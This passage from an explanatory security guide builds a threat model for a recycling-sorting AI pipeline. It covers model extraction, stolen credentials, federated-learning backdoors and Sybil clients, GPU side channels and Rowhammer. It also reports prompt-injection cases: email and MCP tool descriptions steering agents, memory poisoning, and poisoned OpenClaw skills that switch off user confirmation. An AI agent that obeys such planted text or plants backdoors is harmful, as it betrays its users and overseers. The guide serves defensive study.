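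The flaw, CVE-2023-48022, was two years old by then and still unpatched. Ray's developer disputes that it is a flaw, because the documentation tells people to run Ray only on a controlled network. The disagreement is about a trust boundary, since the developer assumes that the user's network keeps strangers out, while some users evidently assume that Ray does.

Cloudflare (2025) recommends strict access control and blocking unauthenticated requests to the interface that accepts jobs. Taking the dashboard off the public internet is one of the easiest fixes in the pipeline. It stops outsiders from reaching the dashboard, but not someone already inside the network.

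An attacker who can run jobs on the training cluster could make money by mining cryptocurrency, but could do the integrator far more harm with the same access. The attacker can probably read the photographs and weights that other jobs use there, and may be able to change the model before anyone signs it.

### Stolen service credentials

With a credential, an attacker can log in normally instead of using an exploit. The malicious models and the fake torchtriton package both collected credentials. The access an attacker gains depends on the credential's permissions. A key that only allows photograph uploads gives "contribute" access to the dataset, while a key that allows model releases gives control of every arm that installs them automatically.

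A key that expires after an hour stops a thief who tries it the next day, but malware can use a stolen key within seconds, so narrow permissions are the more dependable control. Besides limiting the training job to reading the photographs, the integrator can let it write models only to a holding area and require a second person to move a model from there into the registry. A thief with the job's key can then still submit a bad model but can't release it.

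### Queries and model extraction

An attacker who can query a hosted model can attempt model extraction. The number of queries needed depends heavily on whether the service returns probabilities or only labels.

Suppose the model computes a probability *p* from *d* measured features **x**, using weights **w** and a constant *b*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = **w** · **x** + *b*

The attacker knows the input **x** and sees the output *p*, so each query gives one linear equation. A model with *d* features has *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 well-chosen queries reveal it exactly (1,001 queries for 1,000 features).

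If the service returns only a label, the attacker has to search for points where the label changes. By starting from two inputs with different labels and repeatedly testing the midpoint, the attacker can locate such a point in ten queries, to within about a thousandth of the distance between the inputs. The attacker needs about 1,000 of these points, so the total rises to roughly 10,000 queries. The result is approximate and no longer shows how confident the model is.

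Neural networks don't reduce to such a simple set of equations, so an attacker more often labels many photographs with the service's answers and trains a copy of the model on them.

Returning only labels and limiting queries both make it harder to copy a model, but a limit can't be lower than what an honest customer needs. If a plant sends 30,000 photographs a day, a rival posing as a plant of the same size can collect 900,000 answers in a month. Limits therefore stop anonymous visitors but not paying customers, so for customers the integrator has to rely on contracts, identity checks and spotting photographs that don't look like they came from a conveyor belt.

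### Shared tenancy

An attacker needs an account with the cloud provider and some luck with placement to share infrastructure with the integrator. The attacker can then only compete for capacity unless the provider's isolation fails, in which case they may be able to read or change the integrator's data. Attacks on shared accelerators can sometimes bypass software isolation.

Customers can't test very well how a cloud provider separates them from others on the same machine, so this separation belongs among the written assumptions about suppliers. Renting dedicated machines for jobs that handle model weights keeps other customers off the hardware, but it costs more and doesn't remove the risk from the provider's staff. A company can create the same problem internally by letting several teams run jobs on one cluster with the same permissions.

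### Text that an agent reads

Indirect prompt injection, in which an AI agent treats planted text as an instruction, can start wherever the agent reads something a stranger wrote. Vassilev and colleagues compare it to SQL injection, an old attack in which a database treats a user's input as a command. The attacker needs what they call "resource control", meaning control of something the model will read at run time.

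Intel's "contribute" capability describes the attacker's position more precisely. Suppose the integrator has a support agent that can read emails from plants, look up manuals and release a model from the registry.

1. A stranger sends an email. They have added text to the agent's input but can't see the rest of it.
2. The model reads the whole input together, so the stranger now influences its output.
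3. The agent's software turns that output into tool calls. If it does so without checks, the stranger also has influence over the registry.

The attacker gains most at step 3, where the agent acts on one party's text with another party's permissions. Filtering emails makes step 2 less likely to work but can't rule it out, because the same request can be written in endlessly many ways. Taking the release tool away from any agent that reads outside email removes the path to the registry, whatever the email contains.

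Tool descriptions are a less visible version of the same entry point. An agent reads a short description of each tool to decide when to use it. MCP is a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and Chu describes how a malicious MCP server can hide instructions in its tool descriptions to make the agent leak data. A tool's description is usually in the input for every task, whereas a poisoned document has an effect only when a search retrieves it. An operator can review the descriptions and reject later changes.

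An agent's memory can prolong the effect of an attack. Chu cites an attack called MINJA, which used only ordinary queries to plant entries in an agent's memory and succeeded in 98.2% of attempts. That figure measures how often entries were planted. The harm they do depends on the agent's later tasks and tools.

### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can act across a user's accounts and computer without constant supervision. MITRE (2026) published an investigation of it on 9 February, covering four cases from the previous two weeks:

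- A researcher found hundreds of control interfaces open to the internet. They could read credentials for connected services, and instructions typed into the chat gave them full control of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent ran.
- Researchers uploaded a poisoned "skill", an add-on for the agent, to ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry. Hidden instructions in it could run code on the user's system.
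- A researcher showed that one click on a malicious link could change the agent's settings, switch off user confirmation and run commands on the host computer.
- Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer used a web page to make the agent run a script, which planted lasting instructions and let them send it new commands from a remote server.

The investigation added seven techniques to ATLAS. It also identified a design weakness behind several of the attacks. OpenClaw stored web pages, user commands and the output of skills in the same memory, without recording how far to trust each item or when it should expire. A stranger with "contribute" access to one web page could therefore influence the agent's actions long afterwards. MITRE's recommended controls include restricting tool use when untrusted data is involved, dividing the agent into separate components and asking a person to approve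 risky actions.

Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, says that the team identified "chokepoint" techniques that adversaries rely on. Four cases are weak evidence that these techniques are the likeliest, especially as all four were found or demonstrated by researchers, who tend to publish new attacks, while criminals can keep using old ones. The cases are much better evidence of what an attacker with a given kind of access could achieve. OpenClaw's community now maintains its own draft, *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, which covers the agent, the registry and messaging channels.

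The poisoned skill also shows that popularity is weak evidence that a skill can be trusted. The researchers exploited flaws in the registry's interface to create a false impression of trust, and the skill reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.

Criminals have since used the same registry for simpler attacks. The security company Trellix reports that attackers spread password-stealing malware through ClawHub by telling users to paste a command into their terminal or install a fake companion tool to "fix" a problem. This needs no prompt injection, and asking users to approve each of the agent's actions wouldn't stop it, because they run the command themselves.

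## Entry points in training shared among many devices

Suppose the integrator serves 20 recycling plants and trains one model with all of them. With federated learning, it no longer has to collect the plants' photographs in a cloud store that someone could break into, but every plant can now change the shared model.

### One round of federated averaging

The usual way to combine the plants' work is federated averaging, the algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). A round has four steps:

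1. The server chooses *m* clients and sends them the current model, whose weights are θ.
2. Each client trains the model on its own data, usually for several passes.
3. Client *i* sends back its update Δᵢ, which is the difference between its new weights and θ, and the number of examples it used, *n*ᵢ.
4. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more examples, and adds the result to the model:

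θ_new = θ + η (*n*₁Δ₁ + … + *n*ₘΔₘ) / (*n*₁ + … + *n*ₘ)

Here η is the server's learning rate, which sets how much of the average it applies.

| Message | Who can read it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Current model, sent to the clients | The server, the chosen clients, and any gateway that decrypts the traffic | The server, and such a gateway if clients don't check a signature |
| One client's update and example count | The client, such a gateway, and normally the server | The client, and such a gateway if the server doesn't check a signature |
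| The averaged update | The server, and roughly anyone who compares two successive models | The server |

Anyone who can relabel the photographs at a plant also influences its update.

A client can easily lie about its example count because the server can't see its data. If 19 plants each report 1,000 photographs and the twentieth claims 20,000, that plant gets 51% of the weight instead of 5%. The server can prevent this by capping the count or weighting all clients equally. The calculations below assume equal weights and η = 1.

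### How one client can replace the model

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed that a single client can swap the shared model for one of its own. With equal weights, the new model is

θ_new = θ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₘ) / *m*

Suppose the attacker controls client 1 and has prepared a backdoored model, θ\*. Setting θ_new equal to θ\* and solving for the attacker's update gives

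Δ₁ = *m*(θ\* − θ) − (Δ₂ + … + Δₘ)

The attacker can't see the other participants' updates, but late in training these are small and partly cancel out. The attacker therefore ignores them and sends *m*(θ\* − θ), where *m* is the number of participants, θ is the current shared model and θ\* is the backdoored model. The server divides this by *m*, so the new model is θ\* plus a small remainder. For example, to move one weight from 0.50 to 0.80 when 20 plants take part, the attacker sends a change of 6, and averaging adds 0.30 to the weight. An attacker who doesn't know *m* can raise the multiplier each round and test whether the backdoor has appeared.

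Bagdasaryan and colleagues first tried this on an image classifier trained by 100 clients, with the server selecting 10 per round. They wanted the classifier to label cars with certain features, such as racing stripes, as birds. One update in one round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% and didn't affect accuracy on the main task. The backdoor then faded as honest clients continued training. The test conditions made the attack easier, since no honest client had pictures of those cars, and the success rate was measured on altered copies of only three images.

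They also tested a next-word predictor trained on posts by about 80,000 Reddit users. An attacker who controlled eight of these clients could reach 50% accuracy on the backdoor. An attacker who could alter only the clients' training data needed many more. The paper gives this number as both 400 clients and 2.5% of clients, but 2.5% would be about 2,000. Altering the data limits the attacker to updates that training on some dataset would produce, whereas an attacker who controls the client's software can send any update.

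### Clipping

Model replacement depends on sending a very large update, so the obvious defence is to limit the size of updates. Under norm clipping, the server scales any update with ‖Δ‖ greater than a limit *C* down to norm *C*. Averaging then divides each update by *m*, so in one round a client can shift the model by at most *C*/*m* from where it would be if that client had sent no change. If *k* clients are hostile, together they can shift it by at most *kC*/*m*.

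Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested clipping, which limits the size of each client's update, in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. The attacker controlled one client in every round and wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a size below 2. A limit of 3, which lets one client shift the shared model by at most 3/30 = 0.1 per round, stopped the attack with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. A limit of 5 did not stop it, but adding a little random noise to the updates helped.

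The bound of *C*/*m* therefore limits how far the model moves but doesn't guarantee that a small movement is harmless. Sun and colleagues also point out that their attack may not have been the best possible under the limit.

### How often the server draws a hostile client

In a large system, the server draws only a small share of the clients each round. If 0.1% of a very large population is hostile and the server draws 100 clients, about 9.5% of rounds contain at least one hostile client (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). If 0.01% are hostile, about 1% of rounds do.

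Clipping makes these rare appearances less useful to the attacker. At 0.1%, the attacker can expect about 100 updates over 1,000 rounds. Each can move the model by at most *C*/100, so together they can move it by at most about *C*, the size of one clipped update. Honest clients may undo some of that movement.

Random client selection also makes it hard to plan an attack over several rounds. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that draws 10 of its 100 clients each round. A given client has a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking part in five particular rounds in a row. To be 99% sure of having at least four clients in a round, an attacker would need to control about 70 of the 100.

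None of this protects the integrator's 20 plants, because all of them take part in every round.

### Fake clients

An attacker can increase these odds by registering Sybil clients, which are fake identities controlled by one person, rather than breaking into more devices. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) explains that one computer can run many emulated phones, each of which looks like a separate client. The attacker doesn't need real data. In one published attack, every fake client sends an update that pulls the shared model towards a randomly initialised one, whose predictions are no better than guessing.

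Suppose a system has a million honest clients and an attacker registers another 111,000. The attacker then controls about 10% of all clients and can expect to control 10 of every 100 drawn. With clipping, the attacker can still shift the model by about *C*/10 per round, rather than *C*/100.

Mozaffari and colleagues also propose a hybrid attack. The attacker compromises a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data, and uses the generated images to make the fake clients' updates more damaging.

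The main control is registration. An app that anyone can install has to rely on checks that each client is a genuine device. The integrator has a contract with each plant, so it can issue one key per plant. A dishonest plant could still invent cameras if each camera counted as a client, so the integrator should limit the weight given to each plant.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Clipping isn't designed to identify hostile updates. Robust aggregation rules replace the average with a calculation that a few extreme updates can't control. If five plants send changes of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 100 for one weight, the average is 21.6.

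- The median takes the middle value, which is 2. The server does this separately for every weight.
- The trimmed mean drops the *f* highest and *f* lowest values for each weight and averages the rest, where *f* is the number of hostile clients the server wants to tolerate. With *f* = 1, it averages 2, 2 and 3 to get 2.33.
- Krum compares whole updates. For each one, it adds up the squared distances to the *m* − *f* − 2 nearest others, and it keeps only the update with the lowest total. Here that means the two nearest. The updates of 1 and 3 each score 2, the updates of 2 score 1, and the update of 100 scores 19,013, so Krum picks an update of 2.

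Krum keeps a single update, so if it selects the attacker's, no averaging dilutes it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum made their attack more effective. Multi-Krum reduces this problem by averaging several selected updates.

All these rules work best when honest updates resemble one another, and in federated learning they often don't. Suppose the fifth plant is honest but handles mostly green bottles, which are rare elsewhere, and sends a change of 9. The trimmed mean drops it and Krum does not select it. An attacker who sends 4 looks more normal than this honest plant. If the plant's update is excluded every round, the shared model may never learn to recognise green bottles. Dang and colleagues report that mixing or grouping similar updates before applying a robust rule can partly correct this.

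Attackers can exploit the variation among honest updates. In the Little Is Enough attack, the attacker estimates the average and standard deviation σ of honest updates and sends the average plus *z*σ, with *z* small enough to avoid suspicion. The more the plants' data differ, the larger σ is and the further a malicious update can be from the average while still passing as normal.

The rules can also reduce accuracy and add computation when there is no attack. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared them on an image task with 1,000 clients whose data differed. Plain averaging, trimmed mean and clipping all reached 86.6% accuracy, Multi-Krum 86.2% and the median 84.2%, but Krum reached only 46.9%. Krum and Multi-Krum also compare every pair of updates, which takes about 12.5 million comparisons for a round with 5,000 clients.

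### How many hostile clients are plausible

Many attack papers assume that 20% to 50% of clients are hostile. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argue that this is unrealistic for large systems. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them. They put the plausible maximum at 0.1% of clients for attackers who can alter only local data and 0.01% for those who control the client software.

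Their argument is mainly about cost. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and take control of them, rent a large botnet, or build one. They would then have to avoid detection and perhaps pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. A team with that much access could make money more directly by stealing logins or spreading ransomware. The two percentages come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from counts of hacked devices.

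At these rates, the attacks reduced accuracy by no more than one percentage point on all three datasets when clipping, trimmed mean or Multi-Krum was used. For most combinations, this held even when 1% of clients were hostile. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of clients sending manipulated updates, accuracy was unaffected under Multi-Krum and trimmed mean and fell by less than five points under clipping.

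The results for plain averaging are harder to interpret. On FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, the paper's introduction reports that manipulated updates from 0.01% of clients reduced accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4%, but the results section gives a loss of only about two percentage points. Shejwalkar and colleagues also score each attack by the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round. This measure is fair if the operator tests every version and keeps the best. However, they acknowledge that without a defence, a single enormous update stops all further learning, so a model could score well on this measure and still be useless by the last round.

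The study covers only attacks meant to lower overall accuracy, so it doesn't contradict the backdoor results. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' eight clients out of 80,000 are 0.01%, a share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider plausible. Together, the two papers suggest that an attacker with this share of clients may be able to plant a backdoor in an undefended model, but would struggle to damage overall accuracy once the server clips updates.

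Later papers disagree about which attacker is realistic:

- Mozaffari and colleagues accept that fake clients can't get into well-protected systems such as Gboard in large numbers, but think that applications built on third-party software may be vulnerable. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply in advance that a provider with millions of fake accounts should fix its registration checks before it deploys federated learning.
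- *XFED* (2026) proposes an attack in which compromised devices don't need to communicate with one another. This removes the need for a command server, which defenders might notice, but the attacker still has to compromise the devices.
- *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic in practice. It considers a steady supply of backdoored updates over many rounds more plausible.
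- Chen and colleagues ran six backdoor attacks with 1% to 10% hostile clients, random draws and uneven data. Several still worked well on images and text, but results on tables of data were erratic. On one dataset of purchases, an attack succeeded only at a level where the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed, which an operator would notice.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the literature overstates the risk, but the range they call "practical" starts at 100 times the maximum that Shejwalkar and colleagues give for manipulated updates. They also rule out scaled-up updates because these can damage ordinary accuracy, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw no such damage. Chen and colleagues don't report results for attacks on general accuracy.

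Of the 14 federated learning platforms they list, only three include a robust aggregation rule. Nine of the other 11 offer differential privacy, which usually involves clipping, so an operator may have a partial defence available without realising it.

For a threat model, the number of devices is more useful than the percentage. In a system with a billion phones, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, or $2.5 million at $25 each. One hacked camera in a fleet of 1,000 is 0.1%, and one hostile plant at the recycling company is 5%.

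Shejwalkar and colleagues consider manipulated updates unlikely in groups of up to about 100 organisations, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. This argument is reasonable for banks but less convincing for a recycling plant that keeps its gateway in an unlocked cabinet, so the integrator should assume that one plant could send a malicious update.

### What a curious server can learn

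The attacker may be the server's operator or an intruder who has taken over the server. An operator who wants a backdoor can write it directly into the model, so the client's main concern is privacy.

Updates can reveal the data that produced them, and reconstructing this data is called gradient inversion. Consider one unit in the model's first layer that computes *z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* from the brightness of two pixels, *x*₁ and *x*₂. Let *e* be the rate at which the loss changes with *z*. The gradients, which tell training how to adjust each value, are then

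- *e x*₁ for *w*₁
- *e x*₂ for *w*₂
- *e* for *b*

Dividing the first two gradients by the third gives the exact pixel values, provided *e* isn't zero. If the server sees gradients of 0.10, 0.35 and 0.50, the pixels were 0.2 and 0.7. After one training step on one photograph, the client's update is these gradients times a constant, which cancels out in the division.

For a deeper network, the server can try to reconstruct a client's image by starting with a random image, calculating the gradient it would produce, and adjusting it until that gradient matches the client's. This becomes harder as the client does more training before sending its update. For example, a client that makes five passes over 100 photographs in batches of 20 takes 25 steps, each averaged over 20 photographs, so its update mixes many images. A server that is malicious rather than only curious can make reconstruction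 easier by sending the client an altered model whose update reveals more.

### What secure aggregation hides

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any individual update. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a random number that one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

Suppose plants P, Q and R have updates of 2, 3 and 4 for one weight. P and Q agree on the number 10, P and R on 7, and Q and R on 5.

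- P sends 2 + 10 + 7 = 19.
- Q sends 3 − 10 + 5 = −2.
- R sends 4 − 7 − 5 = −8.

The server adds these and gets 9, the same as 2 + 3 + 4. A real protocol uses much larger random numbers so that each message looks random, and it also needs a way to recover when a client drops out.

The sum and the resulting model remain visible, and both may still reveal something about the data. The protection also depends on having several honest clients. If P and Q collude with the server, it can subtract their updates from the total to recover R's. A malicious server can achieve the same result by filling a round with fake (Sybil) clients, so clients need some way to check that the others are real.

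Hiding individual updates also makes poisoning harder to detect. The server can't calculate a median, run Krum or trace a bad update to the client that sent it. It can't clip updates itself either, and a hostile client will ignore a request to clip its own. Sun and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs that an update is within the clipping limit, which would reveal nothing else about the update, but in 2019 making these proofs efficient was still a research problem.

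Some defences offer a partial compromise. The server could combine clients in small groups and compare the group totals, but rejecting a bad group also discards its honest members' work. It can test the finished model on its own data, although a backdoored model can pass such a test. Differential privacy clips clients' updates and adds random noise to limit how much any client can affect the model and how much the model can reveal about that client. Strong privacy usually requires much more noise than Sun and colleagues added. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that differential privacy only partly stopped their attack and made the model less accurate.

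Whether to hide updates from the server depends on the data. If hospitals train on scans, hiding their updates may be worth the loss of poisoning checks. The integrator's photographs mostly show rubbish, so it could reasonably let the server see each plant's update, as long as nobody has photographed the workers. Many operators already let the server see individual updates, or at least have no ready-made alternative. Chen and colleagues found that five of nine industrial platforms don't offer secure aggregation.

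### An intruder at a gateway

If each client encrypts and signs its messages to the server, an intruder at a gateway can delay or drop updates and see when clients take part, but can't read or alter the updates. The intruder can also replay an old update, which the server might accept as new unless each signature covers the round number. Dang and colleagues consider replay a particular risk in asynchronous training, where the server accepts late updates. If the server instead waits for every client, the intruder can stall training by holding back one message.

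An intruder who controls a gateway can do much more if the gateway combines updates before sending them on to save bandwidth. Suppose a plant's gateway averages the updates from 50 cameras, and the server counts the result as 50 of the 200 cameras in a round. The intruder can replace all 50 updates. Even if the server clips the combined update to *C*, the intruder can still move the model by *C*/4, compared with *C*/200 for a single hacked camera. Clipping each camera's update at the gateway doesn't help, because the intruder controls the program that does the clipping.

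The intruder can also replace the model that the server sends to the cameras. The server can prevent this by signing the model, provided the cameras check the signature. Gateways therefore need their own entry in the threat model, even if neither the server nor any camera is compromised.

### Split and decentralised training

In split training, each client runs only the first layers of the model. It sends their outputs, called activations, to a server that runs the rest and returns gradients. This suits devices with little computing power, but the server receives information about every batch rather than one update per round. The server's operator may be able to reconstruct inputs from the activations, and a malicious operator can return false gradients that train the client's layers for a different purpose. A malicious client can send false activations, or false labels if it also supplies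 the labels.

Decentralised training has no central server. Clients exchange updates with one another, either through a collective calculation such as AllReduce, which gives every member the same total, or by averaging with a few neighbours. An intruder therefore has no single point from which to take over the whole process, but there is also no obvious place to check updates. Depending on the method, neighbours may see each other's updates and could attempt gradient inversion. Dang and colleagues note that even AllReduce in a trusted cluster needs authenticated membership, secure connections and a way to handle faulty participants. If 20 plants trained this way, each would have to do checks that the integrator's server could otherwise do for all 20.

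## Entry points in hardware: edge devices, gateways and shared accelerators

Passwords and permissions protect a model only while the underlying hardware works as designed. An attacker who holds a device can measure its emissions or copy its memory without logging in. If an attacker's program shares a graphics processor (GPU) with the victim's, it may be able to corrupt the victim's memory without violating any software access rule.

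At the recycling plant, the attacker with physical access to the device may be the integrator's own customer. The plant owns the arm's computer, but the integrator owns the model on it. If the plant wanted to change suppliers and keep the model, it would have unlimited time to try to copy it from the device.

### Four levels of access

*SoK: A Systems Perspective on Compound AI Threats and Countermeasures* (Banerjee, Sahu et al., 2024) sorts attackers by whether their access is through remote software, privileged software, "digital" hardware (such as sharing a chip with the victim) or physical contact. It describes physical access as common at the edge, where untrusted owners may control the devices. For a factory, it makes sense to divide physical access by how long the attacker needs, since copying a memory card takes minutes and some measurements take weeks.

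| Access | What the attacker needs | What it can give |
|---|---|---|
| Remote exploit | A flaw in a service that the device exposes to a network | Control of the software on every reachable device with that flaw |
| Local process | An ordinary program on the same machine or GPU | Leftover data, timing measurements, errors in other programs' memory |
| Brief handling | Minutes with the device | A copy of its storage, or altered software if the device doesn't check what it starts |
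| Laboratory possession | Days or weeks with the opened device and measuring equipment | The model's structure, and sometimes its weights or secret keys |

The lower rows usually give deeper access to a single device, while a remote exploit can reach many. An attacker who spends a month measuring the computer in one arm gains no control over the other plants unless all the devices share a secret.

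### Copying a stored model

A device that runs a model has to contain it, so an attacker may be able to steal the model just by copying the device's storage. *Mind Your Weight(s)*, a 2021 survey of phone apps, found that many shipped their models unprotected. Encryption often did little to prevent theft, because an app has to decrypt its model before running it, and the researchers could frequently copy the decrypted model from the running app.

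Dedicated AI hardware can have the same problem. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) lists an earlier "cold boot" attack on Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a plug-in accelerator. Cold boot attacks read the data that memory chips hold for a short time after losing power. This one recovered model weights, but not the types of the layers they belonged to.

The integrator can encrypt the storage, keep the key in a protected chip and disable the debug ports that engineers use during development. These measures make brief access to the device much less useful to an attacker, but the weights are still somewhere in the device whenever the arm is sorting bottles. A thief who gets the weights can test evasion attacks on the copy as often as they like, so a limit on queries to the integrator's cloud service no longer helps.

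### Side channels

A side channel is a physical effect of a computation that reveals something about it. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) lists power consumption, electromagnetic emissions, timing, light and sound, and dates the first side-channel attacks, on smartcards and similar devices, to the 1990s. Timing can depend on which branch of a program runs and whether the data is already in fast memory. Power use and emissions vary with the work the circuits are doing. A large neural network layer keeps a chip busy longer than a small one, so a recording of one inference shows the layers as a series of distinct patterns.

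TPUXtract used these patterns to recover the structure of models on Google's Edge TPU, a commercial chip for running AI on small devices. For each layer, the researchers ran about 5,500 possible configurations on the chip, recorded the emissions of each and chose the best match. They kept that configuration when testing the next layer, because the size of one layer's output changes the emissions of the layers after it. Earlier attacks generally had to choose from a limited set of known models, but this method can identify an unpublished one.

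Kurian and colleagues' attack recovered the layer settings of 18 real models with an average accuracy of 99.91%, but it does not recover weights. A typical mistake was to read a layer with 965 nodes as one with 963. However, 17 of the 18 models have layers that combine the outputs of several earlier ones, and the researchers assumed the attacker would guess these connections correctly.

It also needs a lot of access:

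- The team removed the cooling fan and heat sink and scanned the chip with a sensitive probe on a motorised table. They also used a high-end oscilloscope and special equipment to align the recordings.
- The attacker must be able to feed inputs to the device and load other models onto it, though they don't need to see its answers or have administrator rights.
- Each layer takes about three hours. That makes 3.5 days for the smallest model in the test, with 28 layers, and about a month for the largest, with 242.

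The attacker spends most of that time recording their own test models. If recordings from an identical board bought in a shop matched those from the plant's device well enough, the attacker might need only brief access to the device. TPUXtract assumes the same setup for the test models and the target, so this remains a possibility for the threat model to record.

A model's structure is worth less to a thief than its weights, particularly if the integrator started from a well-known published model. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey et al., 2025) cites attacks that recovered weights from small ARM processors, NVIDIA's Jetson edge GPUs and an AMD-Xilinx accelerator that encrypts its models. An attack that recovers weights doesn't always recover the complete model. For an earlier attack on the AMD-Xilinx accelerator, the review in *TPUXtract* lists the weights of only the first two layers.

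Side channels can also expose the data a device processes. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues attacked the same Google chip to recover its inputs. They give biometric features and medical images as examples of the data edge devices process. Keeping data on the device therefore protects it from the cloud provider, but not necessarily from someone near the device with a probe.

### Making the measurements noisier

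*No TPU Left Behind* proposes a defence that works on existing chips. The developer trains several versions of each layer, and the device picks among them at random for every inference. To test it, the researchers compared emissions for one fixed input with emissions for random inputs, using this score:

t = (μ_f − μ_r) / √(σ_f² / N_f + σ_r² / N_r)

Here μ is the average emission, σ² its variance and *N* the number of recordings, for the fixed (f) and random (r) inputs. A score above 4.5 or below −4.5 is the usual sign of a leak. Switching versions raises the variances but doesn't change the averages. If both variances become four times as large, the score halves.

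The defence brought the score below 4.5 for most of a network and changed accuracy by less than 1%. But an attacker can also increase *N*, and four times as many recordings would cancel out a fourfold rise in variance. The defence therefore delays an attack without preventing it, which is more useful against a visitor than against a customer who owns the device. Model size and running time also grow in proportion to the number of versions, which could be a problem for an arm that has to label each item in 100 milliseconds.

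### One flipped bit

Fault injection means disturbing hardware so that it computes or stores something wrong. Some methods, such as briefly changing a chip's supply voltage, require physical access, but an attacker can carry out another, Rowhammer, just by running a program. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells, and rapidly rereading one row can drain charge from its neighbours until a bit changes.

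Researchers had used Rowhammer attacks to flip bits in the memory of computers and phones for years. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to do so in the memory of a separate GPU. It found only eight flippable bits in the four memory banks tested, but flipping one was enough to ruin a model.

The reason lies in how computers store numbers. A 16-bit floating-point weight has one bit for its sign, five for an exponent *e* and ten for a fraction *m*, and its size is normally

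2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *m*/1024)

The highest exponent bit adds 16 to the exponent, so changing it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. Changing the lowest fraction bit alters the weight by less than 0.1%.

The experiments agree with this arithmetic. The researchers tried four of the flips on five image classifiers. Two flips hit the highest exponent bit and cut every model's accuracy to about 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. ResNet50, for example, fell from 80.26% to 0.08% with one and 0.02% with the other. The other two flips hit fraction bits and had almost no effect. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each flipping a bit in a different weight, but the two damaging flips usually needed no more than eight attempts.

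The attack depended on several conditions:

- The GPU was an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation model with GDDR6 memory, and its error correction was off.
- The attacker could run programs on the GPU while taking turns with the victim.
- The victim used a memory manager that immediately reuses freed memory, which let the attacker steer the victim's weights onto the weak cell.
- The weights were 16-bit numbers. None of the known flips hit the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit weight.

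The team found no flips on an RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory. They also point out that two NVIDIA features would have blocked this attack, because one divides the memory between customers and the other gives one customer the whole GPU.

An operator would soon notice a classifier whose outputs had become no better than chance, so this attack suits someone who wants to stop production. A backdoor would need more precise changes.

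### When error correction fails

NVIDIA recommended error-correcting code (ECC) memory as the main defence. It stores extra bits that let the hardware repair any single flipped bit in a 16-byte block and detect two flipped bits. In the GPUHammer tests, turning on ECC slowed AI programs by 3% to 10%.

That was enough until *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) described a much stronger attack on the same memory. The attack produced 114,488 flips per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. The effect on ECC is more than proportional, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of flips. If flips landed at random, 16 in a gigabyte would put two in the same block about once in 560,000 tries, while 114,488 would produce about 98 such pairs on average.

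With ECC switched on, the team found 94 uncorrectable errors in four banks, about half a gigabyte. Each one stopped every program on the GPU until a reset, and the errors occurred about once an hour. Using a published repair time of 0.3 hours, the team estimates that an attacker could keep a cloud machine offline about 23% of the time.

Lin and colleagues also found one triple flip, which ECC treated as a single error and miscorrected without raising an alarm. After four days of preparation, this flip let an ordinary program take full control of the host computer in under two minutes. The IOMMU, a component that restricts which parts of main memory a GPU can reach, didn't prevent it. The GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects a double flip, so the researchers could also exploit some of these flips, but only with the IOMMU off.

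This second attack does not require another customer on the GPU. On an edge server at the plant, a compromised plug-in with few permissions could use it to take over the whole machine. The team caused bit flips on all four of the A4000 to A6000 cards they tested, but demonstrated the takeover only on the A6000. They saw no flips on newer GDDR6 cards or on GPUs with other memory types. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that two related attacks affected most of 25 GDDR6 cards but none of the GDDR6X or GDDR7 cards.

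ECC is only a partial defence, and some customers can't use it. The cloud provider that rented three of the cards to the GPUThor team offered no way to switch it on. BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* describes consumer GPUs without ECC as completely unprotected against another attack in this family. Where ECC is on, administrators can watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, but the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

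NVIDIA published a security notice on 21 August 2026, and the GPUThor researchers plan to release their code on 15 November, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. The release will reduce the skill needed to repeat the attack. OSG (2026), which sends security notices to research computing centres, reports that GPUThor has no CVE number, the standard label for a known vulnerability. Teams that rely on scanners to match equipment against CVE numbers could miss it.

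### Updates and gateways

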